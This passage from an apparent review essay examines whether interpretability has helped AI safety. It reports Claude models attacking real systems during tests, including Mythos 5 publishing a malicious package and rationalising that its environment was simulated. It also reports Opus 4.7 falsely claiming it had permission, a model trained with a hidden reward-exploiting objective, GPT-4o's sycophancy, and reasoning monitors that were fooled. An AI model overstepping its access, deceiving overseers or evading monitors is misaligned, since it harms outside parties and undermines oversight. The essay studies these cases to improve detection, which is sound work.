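One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, all writing to a stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per number. Another reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. The network for famous names rejects Peyton Ruth by a margin of only 0.5, so a stray signal slightly larger than that would make it classify the name as famous. A model could correct such errors, but Linsefors thinks the correction would probably take more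 capacity than the overlap saved.

She also points to Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition would lead us to expect more. The comparison is useful because the method doesn't assume that neurons are the units, but the model was small and the decomposition was incomplete.

Anthropic's researchers agree with her about the residual stream. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that so many features share the residual stream that two unrelated ones can appear strongly connected. Even a perfect list of features would not remove these false connections. But in August 2026 they still treated neurons as polysemantic too, meaning that a neuron contributes to several features depending on the context.

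An older study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), suggests that the answer varies by layer. It used probes to look for more than 100 features in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, combinations of neurons represented many features in superposition. In middle layers, some features seemed to have their own neurons. Nobody has a complete list of the features a large language model uses, so nobody can count whether they outnumber its neurons. Superposition in these models remains a hypothesis, as does Cammarata's alternative.

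### Whether neurons explain behaviour

Neurons have practical advantages as units of study, even if some are hard to interpret. They are part of the model, so researchers don't have to train a substitute that reconstructs the activations imperfectly. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers can be compared.

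Directions in activation space, the usual alternative to single neurons, aren't always clean units either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering direction that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also trained two directions that each steer a model well towards one task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated one. He chose these directions as demonstrations, so they don't show how often ordinary features behave this way.

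Neurons are found only in the MLP layers, so studying them leaves out attention and the residual stream. Dan Balsam of Goodfire told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected researchers to need several tools. He considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects parameter decomposition to work better for attention and a different method to suit the residual stream.

The best evidence that neurons can together explain a model's behavior comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which predates Cammarata's essay. The researchers traced circuits through neurons and found them as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. On two-step questions like Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas prompt, small sets of neurons carried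 out single steps, such as finding the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

A hundred neurons is far fewer than the 286,000 that the largest Gemma needs per word because Arora and colleagues explain one choice on a narrow task, whereas inneratom-ai's count covers everything that affects the prediction. People also already knew which steps to look for in both of Arora and colleagues' tasks. Facts are spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

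Descriptions of neurons are already good enough for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to help show how most of the unlearning methods they tested hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, as Nanda had suspected.

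Whether a test can show that descriptions would help with a new and dangerous behaviour depends on the text researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants Goodfire's methods tested on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd strings that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. On ordinary text, an accurate description may tell a researcher little more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

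## Has interpretability helped with real safety and engineering problems?

In August 2025 Potts asked whether interpretability had helped to solve any real safety problem. His test case was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, which had become extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. People noticed this from its answers. Informal analysis found the causes, and OpenAI fixed the problem by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody traced the sycophancy to a circuit or an activation, and no measurement of the model's internals gave a warning. Potts wrote that a meaningful contribution from interpretability would have convinced him that the field could help with safety, but he had no such success to cite.

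If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. More than a year later, Barez and colleagues are still unsure whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

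The closest thing to an answer came within weeks of Potts's challenge, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic's steering experiment exposed misbehaviour that its usual tests had missed, and more realistic tests would have been hard to write. The experiment did not, however, make the model behave better.

### Searching for a planted objective

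*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (March 2025), compared people who could look inside a language model with people who couldn't. The researchers gave the model a secret aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about such flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

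Four teams then searched for the aim without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find the aim.

The game showed that auditors can succeed when they have enough access, but it didn't show how much of their success came from interpretability. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals, and searching documents requires no interpretability. A fairer comparison would have included a team with the data but no access to activations. One team without access is also very little evidence, since another might have asked better questions. And the researchers had planted the aim using documents that discussed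 it openly, so both the data and the model's features offered unusually clear clues, whereas an aim that arose by accident might leave none.

### Probes in deployed systems

Among interpretability methods, probes have the strongest case for everyday use. A deployed model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds very little computation, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model can add a lot.

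Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) tested probes that detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks, mainly against a language model instructed to judge the same conversations. Existing probe designs performed poorly on text much longer than their training examples, a serious fault in a product that accepts very long inputs. New designs helped with length, but the probes also needed more varied training data to handle other differences from the training examples. Using a probe together with the language model gave the best accuracy with little computation. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini.

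Anthropic combined the two methods in a similar way in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a system for blocking requests for dangerous help. Classifiers that need little computing power screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of computing power, the second uses 100, and 2% of exchanges reach the second. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per exchange, compared with 100 if the second classifier checked everything. Anthropic's complete system used a fortieth of the computing power needed to run its baseline classifier on every exchange, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

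This is a measured commercial benefit, though part of the saving comes from the two-stage arrangement, which would save money with any cheap first check. Adding linear probes to the other classifiers also made the system harder to trick, presumably because the two kinds of classifier make different mistakes. A purely behavioural monitor could do most of the same work at a higher price. These probes detect harmful requests and answers, which a careful reader could usually recognise from the text, so their success is only weak evidence that a probe could detect a model that hides its intentions.

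Dangerous conversations are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,000, someone has to sort 90 dangerous conversations from about 1,000 harmless ones. A probe also depends on its training examples. Developers can collect plenty of harmful requests, but they have few if any confirmed cases of a capable model deceiving them in earnest, so Nanda's doubts about a clean scan apply to probes too.

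### Whether Claude knew the targets were real

In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told to attack fictional targets and informed that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July Anthropic said that, judging by their written reasoning, the models seemed to have taken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September it conceded that this evidence did not justify such a strong claim about their beliefs.

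The September assessment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. To find out whether this was a sincere mistake, the investigators read the reasoning, paused the run to ask the model questions, edited the record and let the model continue from there, and examined its activations.

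They had two tools for studying the activations. A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into a paragraph of English, parts of which may be made up. The *T-lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word, such as "probably".

| What the investigators measured in Mythos 5 | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it read as coming from a real system | During the run, then by fresh copies shown one piece at a time | 1%, then 79% |
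| Answers admitting possible real harm | Ordinary question, then one described as private | 13%, then 27% |
| Reasoning that said the target might be real, at one decision point | Original record, then with signs of a real system added | About 11%, then 88% |
| Going ahead with the action at that same point | Original record, then with those signs added | About 45% both times |
| Activations resembling words of doubt | Matched control, then sentences calling the environment simulated | 8.2%, then 11.6% |

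The results in the first four rows required no access to activations. They support the main conclusion that Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system but tended to explain it away once it was pursuing the task, and that becoming more doubtful did not stop it. The gap in the first row is probably somewhat inflated, because the investigators asked the fresh copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model was working on its task. The third and fourth rows are more persuasive because only the evidence changed. When the investigators added a line stating plainly that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route for uploading the package.

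The difference in the last row is small, but the natural language autoencoder gave a more striking result. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the autoencoder described it as real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. In one case, the reasoning described a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real one. But the 19% figure would be more informative if compared with the rate in a run where the environment really was simulated. The model was also viewing real web pages, so "real" might describe how they looked rather than a belief the model was hiding.

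The investigators also looked for signs of rationalisation, and found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. Some readings described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes an innocent interpretation: the model was writing an argument for continuing, and the tool may have just described that text. In a second incident, involving an unreleased research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the model continued its task, but not reliably in answers where it agreed to stop. This difference does little to rule out the innocent interpretation, because an answer that agrees to stop contains no argument for continuing.

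Anthropic describes the internal evidence on Mythos 5 as weakly suggestive and inconclusive by itself. It trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. In a third incident, investigators learned a good deal from questions alone. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, and its output usually stated that it had permission to attack. When the investigators asked who had given permission, its answer every time was that nobody had.

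Internal methods still had something to add in the Mythos 5 case, where the written reasoning was under suspicion. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed this incident because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. A reliable internal signal of the model's doubt would be valuable in such a case, but the assessment doesn't show that anyone has one yet. Anthropic's audits before release hadn't found signs of misbehaviour this severe either. The tests it has since added are behavioural, and include a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

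### Web agents that invent buttons

Agents, which take many actions in a row, also make ordinary engineering mistakes. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied one such mistake in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but it sometimes chose one that wasn't on the list. When asked to find a used Tesla on one site, for example, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't there. Invented actions like this made up 32.6% of the 2,071 recorded.

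The researchers worked through most of the standard tools:

1. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. It predicted whether the coming action would be invented with a score of 0.80 (0.5 is guessing), before the model had written a word.
2. They steered the model along the probe's direction. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.
3. They strengthened or weakened particular attention heads and MLP layers. The best of many combinations corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.
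4. They corrupted different parts of the prompt and restored activations one at a time. The list of actions clearly influenced the choice, but they couldn't tell what about the list led the model astray.
5. They searched the features of ready-made sparse autoencoders and found none that explained the mistakes.

Steering had a large effect. Without it, about 326 of every 1,000 actions would be invented and 674 valid. Steering would correct 277 of the invented actions and spoil 47 of the valid ones, leaving about 96 bad actions. But a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. The direction was therefore tied to one prompt format, and a developer who redesigned the prompt might have to find it again.

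A few lines of ordinary code can catch invented actions much more simply, by comparing the model's choice with the list of valid actions and rejecting it before anything happens if it isn't there. This check catches every invented action and never rejects a valid one. The probe gives an earlier warning, and steering may avoid a second attempt, but neither is needed to detect the failure. The check doesn't show why the model invents actions or whether an action on the list is sensible.

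The researchers mainly wanted to explain the mistake, and they think they only partly succeeded. Standard circuit methods compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "key" and "keys", but web pages rarely come in such pairs. When the researchers made their own pairs by deleting the action the model had chosen, the model invented a replacement only 38% of the time, and the two runs soon had too little in common to compare. The model also didn't always get its information from the same place. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that methods developed on single, tidy prompts rely on assumptions that don't hold for agents. The model was small by the standards of 2026, but more capable agents work through longer histories, which makes these difficulties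 worse.

### The weight outside reviewers give to internal evidence

Developers also use evidence about their models' motives to argue that the models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Three concern the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, and the way it trained the current models. The fourth is its alignment assessment, and readings of a model's internals would mainly contribute there.

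METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Evidence from the models' internals can't have contributed much to their agreement, because it concerns what a model is inclined to do and they relied mainly on what it is able to do.

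METR's review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report, so METR could not repeat any measurement of activations. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR has much wider access for its later investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, including to transcripts and staff.

OpenAI has started to let outsiders work inside the company, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is to send interpretability researchers and use its own platform to analyse model internals. According to the OpenAI announcement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will mainly monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment, and its findings are chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers.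 Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. Goodfire's independence is also open to question because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on a task's scoring, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have records of earlier runs and the raw chains of thought of a handful of models. This is mostly behavioural evidence, although Transluce may use some of its own tools. OpenAI isn't paying for the work, but it can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI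 keeps internal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the scheme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Goodfire's assignment could produce the success story that Potts was missing. Goodfire would have to find a training-run fault that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI would have to use the finding to correct it. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but outsiders could judge a claim of success only if OpenAI also disclosed what its existing tests had found in the same run.

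## Why insiders and outsiders judge the same record differently

People often say that interpretability researchers dwell on failed results while outsiders are hopeful. No one seems to have published a survey comparing both groups' answers to the same questions about the field's progress. Mosbach and colleagues came closest by surveying 138 people in natural language processing, but they asked how much interpretability research had helped other work, and they did so before most of the results now in dispute. The other evidence is public statements, and people with strong opinions are more likely to make them.

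Some of those statements contradict the remark. In a paper for the August 2025 meeting, "Interpretability: the next 5 years", Potts called technical progress "incredible" and said that success stories were increasing fast, but that outsiders responded with scepticism or dismissal. He called it an awkward time for the field. Less than a month earlier, Nanda had explained to Wiblin why he had given up on completely understanding models. Both men are experienced insiders, and they were judging nearly the same body of work.

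### How people received Cammarata's essay

The fullest case so far is Cammarata's essay of October 2026, in which he argues that most neurons in language models are readable. The essay is 26,000 words long, and its summary begins "I think I have good news". MIT Technology Review called the claim explosive in a 19 October article headlined "We were looking at it wrong". According to *Media Monitor*, the article quoted one researcher calling the essay a major moment in scientific history and another calling it the most important AI paper of the year. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) offered "a glimmer of hope for those worried about AI safety".

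The same MIT Technology Review article included three much less enthusiastic responses. Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

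Cammarata is an insider who had long been pessimistic, so this isn't a simple case of hopeful outsiders and gloomy insiders. The two admirers were researchers too, but *Media Monitor* doesn't name them or their specialities, so they can't be counted on either side. Cammarata also agreed with part of the criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that his findings were not a full solution, and that nobody yet knew how much combinations of neurons matter.

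Timing probably helped the essay's reception. It appeared after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, often without the companies noticing, and the industry wanted better ways to oversee them. Cammarata said he thought his message offered hope to AI safety researchers who had little. People may have welcomed the essay so warmly partly because they needed good news, which doesn't affect whether it is right.

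### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He was counting parts that have a readable main job, while Hilton's 0.01% was a judgment of how much of the whole computation anyone understands. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 9,000, but they measure different things, so the gap doesn't show how much the two men disagree.

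A made-up network shows how far apart such figures can be. It has two layers of 1,000 neurons each, and every neuron in the first layer is connected to every neuron in the second, making 1,000,000 connections. Researchers have written accurate labels for 1,800 of the 2,000 neurons (90%), but they have worked out what only 100 of the connections do (0.01%). Someone who knew only the 90% figure would greatly overestimate how well the researchers could explain the network's answers.

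The two figures also use different standards. A neuron can count towards the 90% even if its description doesn't predict how strongly it will respond to a particular word. Small errors of this kind can add up in a long computation. Suppose an answer depends on 88 steps, and researchers have a 90% chance of describing each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that they describe every step correctly is 0.9⁸⁸, or slightly less than 0.01%. This example only shows that researchers can describe the parts well and still explain the whole poorly. It doesn't reconstruct Hilton's estimate, because real errors would not be independent and many would not matter.

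Model size probably matters less. Hilton was writing about the most capable models and Cammarata's figure comes from a model with 32 billion parameters, but Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Several other percentages are easy to confuse with these two.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Cammarata | Neurons that are easy to interpret in the last layer of a retrained image classifier |
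| 95% | Tigges and colleagues | How often an AI judge with a neuron's description could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text |
| About 90% | Cammarata | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B with one main job |
| Less than 0.01% | Hilton | The inner workings of top-tier models that researchers understand |
| Zero | Gao | The score of every existing method on the strictest tests his team can devise |

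Gao published his figure almost a year before Cammarata's essay and gave it as a reason to be ambitious. He and Hilton both put current understanding at or near zero, so a very low figure does not in itself make someone a pessimist.

Both the 90% and the 0.01% are imprecise. Cammarata warns readers not to rely too heavily on any single score of this kind, and *Media Monitor* gives no method for Hilton's figure, which is probably a rough judgement. Hilton's figure is closer to what someone worried about safety needs to know, because a dangerous behaviour is likely to depend on many parts working together. Cammarata's is easier to check, since anyone with enough computing power can download the same model and audit its neurons.

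### What people compare the field with

People judge the same state of knowledge differently partly because they start with different expectations. A picture caption in the Hindustan Times article gives the older view, that a model packs concepts together in a way "humans have no hope of understanding". A reader who expects that will find even one readable neuron remarkable. Amodei has met people who are surprised and alarmed to learn that developers don't understand their own models, because they had assumed that somebody did.

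Insiders often compare the field with what they once hoped it would do. In the introduction to his interview with Nanda, Wiblin describes Nanda's most ambitious vision as "probably dead", but he also credits the field with "some major successes" and predicts that it will supply some of the best tools for AI safety. A journalist could quote this page accurately in either a gloomy or a cheerful article.

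The introduction also suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be enough to help people muddle through. That works out to about 81% overall (0.9 × 0.9). These figures describe a hope for a future tool and are unrelated to Cammarata's 90%.

A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, can also be read in two ways. After months of work, the researchers found a group of internal parts that seemed to be involved in one specific task, but those parts did the task less well when they slightly changed its format. In their article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott count this as evidence that the field has produced almost nothing. Someone who had expected such a large model to be completely unreadable could count it as a partial success.

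Many machine-learning researchers make a third comparison, judging interpretability against methods that improve a model's performance. Nanda told Wiblin that the field's culture tends to make researchers focus on whether a model's output is good and ignore what happens inside the model. That would explain much of the dismissal Potts describes, which comes from outsiders who know a great deal about AI.

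Insiders may also be unusually hard on themselves. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts contrasts them with researchers in post-training, the later stages of a model's development. He writes that when post-training had problems, its researchers "simply carried on with their work and made progress", whereas interpretability researchers declared a crisis. This is one insider's impression, and he is defending his field. But if he is right, outsiders who compare the two fields by how much their researchers complain will underrate interpretability.

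Of the explanations considered here, I think "different starting points" is the best supported, because it covers dismissive outsiders as well as hopeful ones, though the name seems too narrow.

The choice of comparison also explains how one person can sound both hopeful and disappointed in the same interview. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because nobody has surveyed people about what they compare the field with.

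### Baselines and memorable examples

Insiders and outsiders also differ in what they know about simpler methods. Goodfire opens its case for optimism with the episode in which GPT-4o flattered its users, and argues that OpenAI's usual tests had given it little insight into what it was changing inside the model. Potts used the same episode to test whether interpretability had met the need for such insight, and found that people had diagnosed and fixed the problem without it. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader who knows only Goodfire's could easily take the need for interpretability as a sign that its methods work.

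People who can't judge the experiments must rely on other clues. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a self-described outsider expected bad news about sparse autoencoders to be overblown. The outsider reasoned that about half of mechanistic interpretability was work on autoencoders, and that so many talented people were unlikely to be wrong. This is often a sensible way to judge an unfamiliar field, but it worked badly here because researchers had adopted the tool widely before they compared it carefully with simpler ones.

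But knowing the baselines does not reliably separate the two groups. A machine-learning professor may be dismissive because they know the baselines very well. Someone who works in the field every day may still prefer to talk about its successes, as Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, did on a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The summary of the episode, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, credits sparse autoencoders with "breakthrough results in resolving superposition".

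Memorable examples may also have made readers more hopeful, though this is a guess. *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article describes just one technical finding, Cammarata's new reading of the neuron for cats and cars. The Hindustan Times caption is about the same kind of overlap. Journalists chose the example they found easiest to explain, but it comes from a 2014 image classifier, and the hope for AI safety depends on language models. For those, *Media Monitor* mentions only that Cammarata and his colleagues planned to publish results soon.

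### Whether corrections reach as many people

Another explanation, which Wiblin put to Nanda, is that exciting and widely popularised results had repeatedly turned out to be wrong or weaker than they first seemed. If the original claims reach many more people than the corrections, outsiders will be too hopeful even if every journalist reports accurately.

The coverage of Cammarata's essay only partly fits this. The criticism appeared in the same article as the praise. A second overview, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), still includes the objections from Potts, Hilton and Nanda, even though it was based on a single article about the MIT Technology Review piece.

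Headlines lost much more. The headline on 高's article said that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay, the 99% figure applies to one layer of an image classifier that Cammarata had retrained. Cammarata bears some responsibility for the tone, because he titled his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", although he labelled it a working hypothesis. When Tigges and colleagues published the companion study on 10 November, they wrote that their results do not mean "that every neuron means one thing", a qualification the October headlines lacked.

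This explanation is plausible but so far rests on a few examples. To find out whether they are typical, someone would have to count how many people saw each well-known claim and how many saw its correction.

### Bad news grows in the telling too

Outsiders can also exaggerate failures. Hendrycks and Hiscott's article exists in two versions, both dated 15 May 2025, whose opening sentences describe the same decision differently. According to the version on the AI Frontiers website, Google DeepMind researchers were "deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders", their leading approach, while according to the newsletter version, Google DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability".

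The website's version is accurate. One team at Google DeepMind had moved most of its effort away from one method, but it has continued to study the insides of models. Readers of the newsletter could reasonably have concluded that a leading AI company had given up on the field. The two versions carry the same date, so it isn't clear whether one was meant to correct the other.

Both versions also overstate an older failure, with the claim that saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of a model to random values. In the tests that Adebayo and colleagues ran, this was true of Guided Backpropagation, but plain gradient maps and GradCAM changed a great deal. Without that distinction, a reader would think that the whole family of methods had failed. The omission makes the field's record look simpler and worse than it is. The 99% headline also oversimplified the record, but in the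 field's favor.

### Money and reputation

Goodfire has an obvious reason to be optimistic, because it sells interpretability tools and its value depends on whether people expect them to work. It has also stayed optimistic while the theory behind its optimism changed. Ho's podcast presented autoencoders as a way to resolve superposition, while Cammarata, his employee, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation and that researchers can study neurons directly. Both accounts suit Goodfire's business, but people can honestly stay confident in a goal while changing their minds about how to reach it, so the shift doesn't prove that commercial interest shaped either claim.

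OpenAI's talks with Goodfire show how much such confidence can be worth. The Information reported that OpenAI had explored paying more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February 2026, and a second article there described the talks as being about a possible acquisition or partnership. The talks began in the summer, before the essay appeared, so its reception did not prompt them. But OpenAI was then struggling to understand its own security breaches, and a company in that position might pay a great deal for even a partial explanation.

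Some coverage did not treat the talks as proof that the technology works. In *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire für über 5 Mrd*, Seyfferth (2026) attributed the story to The Information and separated what was known from what was still unknown. The article came out on 16 November, the day OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. OpenAI's rules for these assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI evidently recognizes that such relationships need oversight.

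Sceptics have interests as well. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that mechanistic interpretability gets its attention mainly because Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers like it, but give no evidence of how those grantmakers make decisions. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, the approach they recommend instead, which would benefit if money and researchers moved to it. Nanda also has a practical reason for caution. He told Wiblin that he wants DeepMind's safety team to be honest when an alarming demonstration turns out to be harmless, so that decision-makers will believe the team when a danger is real.

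Interests like these are a reason to check a claim, and the most useful check is whether people elsewhere get the same result. Arora and colleagues also found neurons useful for narrow tasks, as did Shone and Dunlap, which supports some of Cammarata's optimism. However, Shone and Dunlap worked on a programme run by Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire. No one has yet checked the 90% figure in this way.

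## How to tell a trustworthy interpretability result

Readers can check any new claim about what happens inside a model with the tests that exposed the field's false starts. The example below applies seven tests to the claim "this feature detects deception". The researcher, the model and all the numbers are invented.

Suppose a language model plays a used-car dealer who knows a car has a fault. A researcher collects 500 answers in which the model lies about the fault and 500 in which it admits the fault. One sparse autoencoder feature is active in 90% of the lies and 5% of the honest answers, so the researcher claims that the feature detects deception.

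### Whether the feature does anything

A claim that links a feature to lying could mean that the feature detects lies, as a smoke detector responds to fires without causing them, or that it is part of how the model lies. A correlation is enough to support the first reading if it holds wherever people use the detector. The second reading is stronger and needs an intervention on the feature, because activations may contain a lot of information that the model never uses.

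The researcher therefore runs 1,000 new conversations twice, once with the feature on and once with it off. The model lies in 60% of the conversations with the feature on and 45% with it off. Switching off an unrelated feature of similar strength lowers the rate only to 59%, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop to 45%.

A second test separates necessity from sufficiency. Barez and colleagues give a formula for each in their November 2026 survey:

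necessity = 1 − (lying without the feature / normal lying) = 1 − 45/60 = 25%

sufficiency = lying with only the feature active / normal lying = 6/60 = 10%

The researcher gets the 6% by holding every part of the model except the feature at its values from honest conversations. The feature contributes to some lies, but the model tells most of its lies without it, and the feature alone seldom produces one.

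Necessity and sufficiency scores can each mislead on their own. If either of two features can make the model lie, removing one changes nothing, so that feature scores 0% on necessity even though it scores 100% on sufficiency. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists such backup routes among the field's common pitfalls. A feature that the model needs to write any sentence at all scores 100% on necessity and 0% on sufficiency.

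The choice of measurement matters too. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. A patch counts as successful if it raises the probability of the answer "urgent". Suppose a patch raises that probability from 20% to 30%, but also raises the probability of "not urgent" from 40% to 60%. "Not urgent" is still twice as likely, so the patch hasn't changed the model's decision.

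### Whether something simpler does as well

The researcher picked the best of 30,000 features, so it could easily have done well by luck. Even if none of the features had anything to do with deception, about 30 would pass a test that useless features pass one time in 1,000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar mistake in neuroscience, where a brain scan of a dead fish seemed to show activity because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for them.

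Researchers should therefore give the competing methods as many attempts as they gave the feature. In the invented case, the researcher chooses the best candidate of each kind on one set of conversations, then scores it on a second set in which half the answers are lies and half are honest.

| Detector | Correct |
|---|---|
| The feature | 92% |
| Best of 30,000 random directions | 71% |
| Best feature from a model with random parameters | 74% |
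| A classifier that counts words | 91% |

The two random comparisons suggest that the feature reflects something the model learned. A high score alone would not establish this, because autoencoders trained on random models can also produce high scores. The word counter does nearly as well as the feature, so these lies are easy to recognise from the text, and a developer would gain little by looking inside the model.

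Many papers don't compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, which a developer would probably try first. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls for these comparisons and describes testing interpretability methods only against one another as "grading on a curve".

### Whether it works on new cases

Before looking at more data, the researcher writes down two predictions. The feature should be active when the dealer misleads a customer by leaving out the fault, and inactive when the model writes a short story about a magic car. Both predictions fail. The feature is active in 12% of the misleading omissions and 84% of the stories. Having written the predictions down makes it harder for the researcher to decide afterwards that omissions aren't really deception and that fiction is a kind of lying.

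The researcher also tests the feature on new data, where it detects only 41% of a coding agent's lies about having tested its work. Retraining the autoencoder five times with different random seeds produces a close match to the feature in three runs. A second language model has no similar feature.

Real features have failed in the same way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Testing a claim on other models or training stages can also show which part of it is sound. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single stage of training. They cite an exception that followed circuits across stages and model sizes. The overall mechanisms stayed the same while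 the neurons involved changed considerably, so a claim about the mechanism could be right even if a claim about a particular neuron did not generalise.

The sixth test is whether the researcher reports what the explanation doesn't account for. In this example, switching off the feature reduces lying from 60% to 45%, so three quarters of the lies remain. The researcher reads them and finds that most are lies of omission. Readers wouldn't learn this from a paper that showed only the successful cases.

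### A rival explanation

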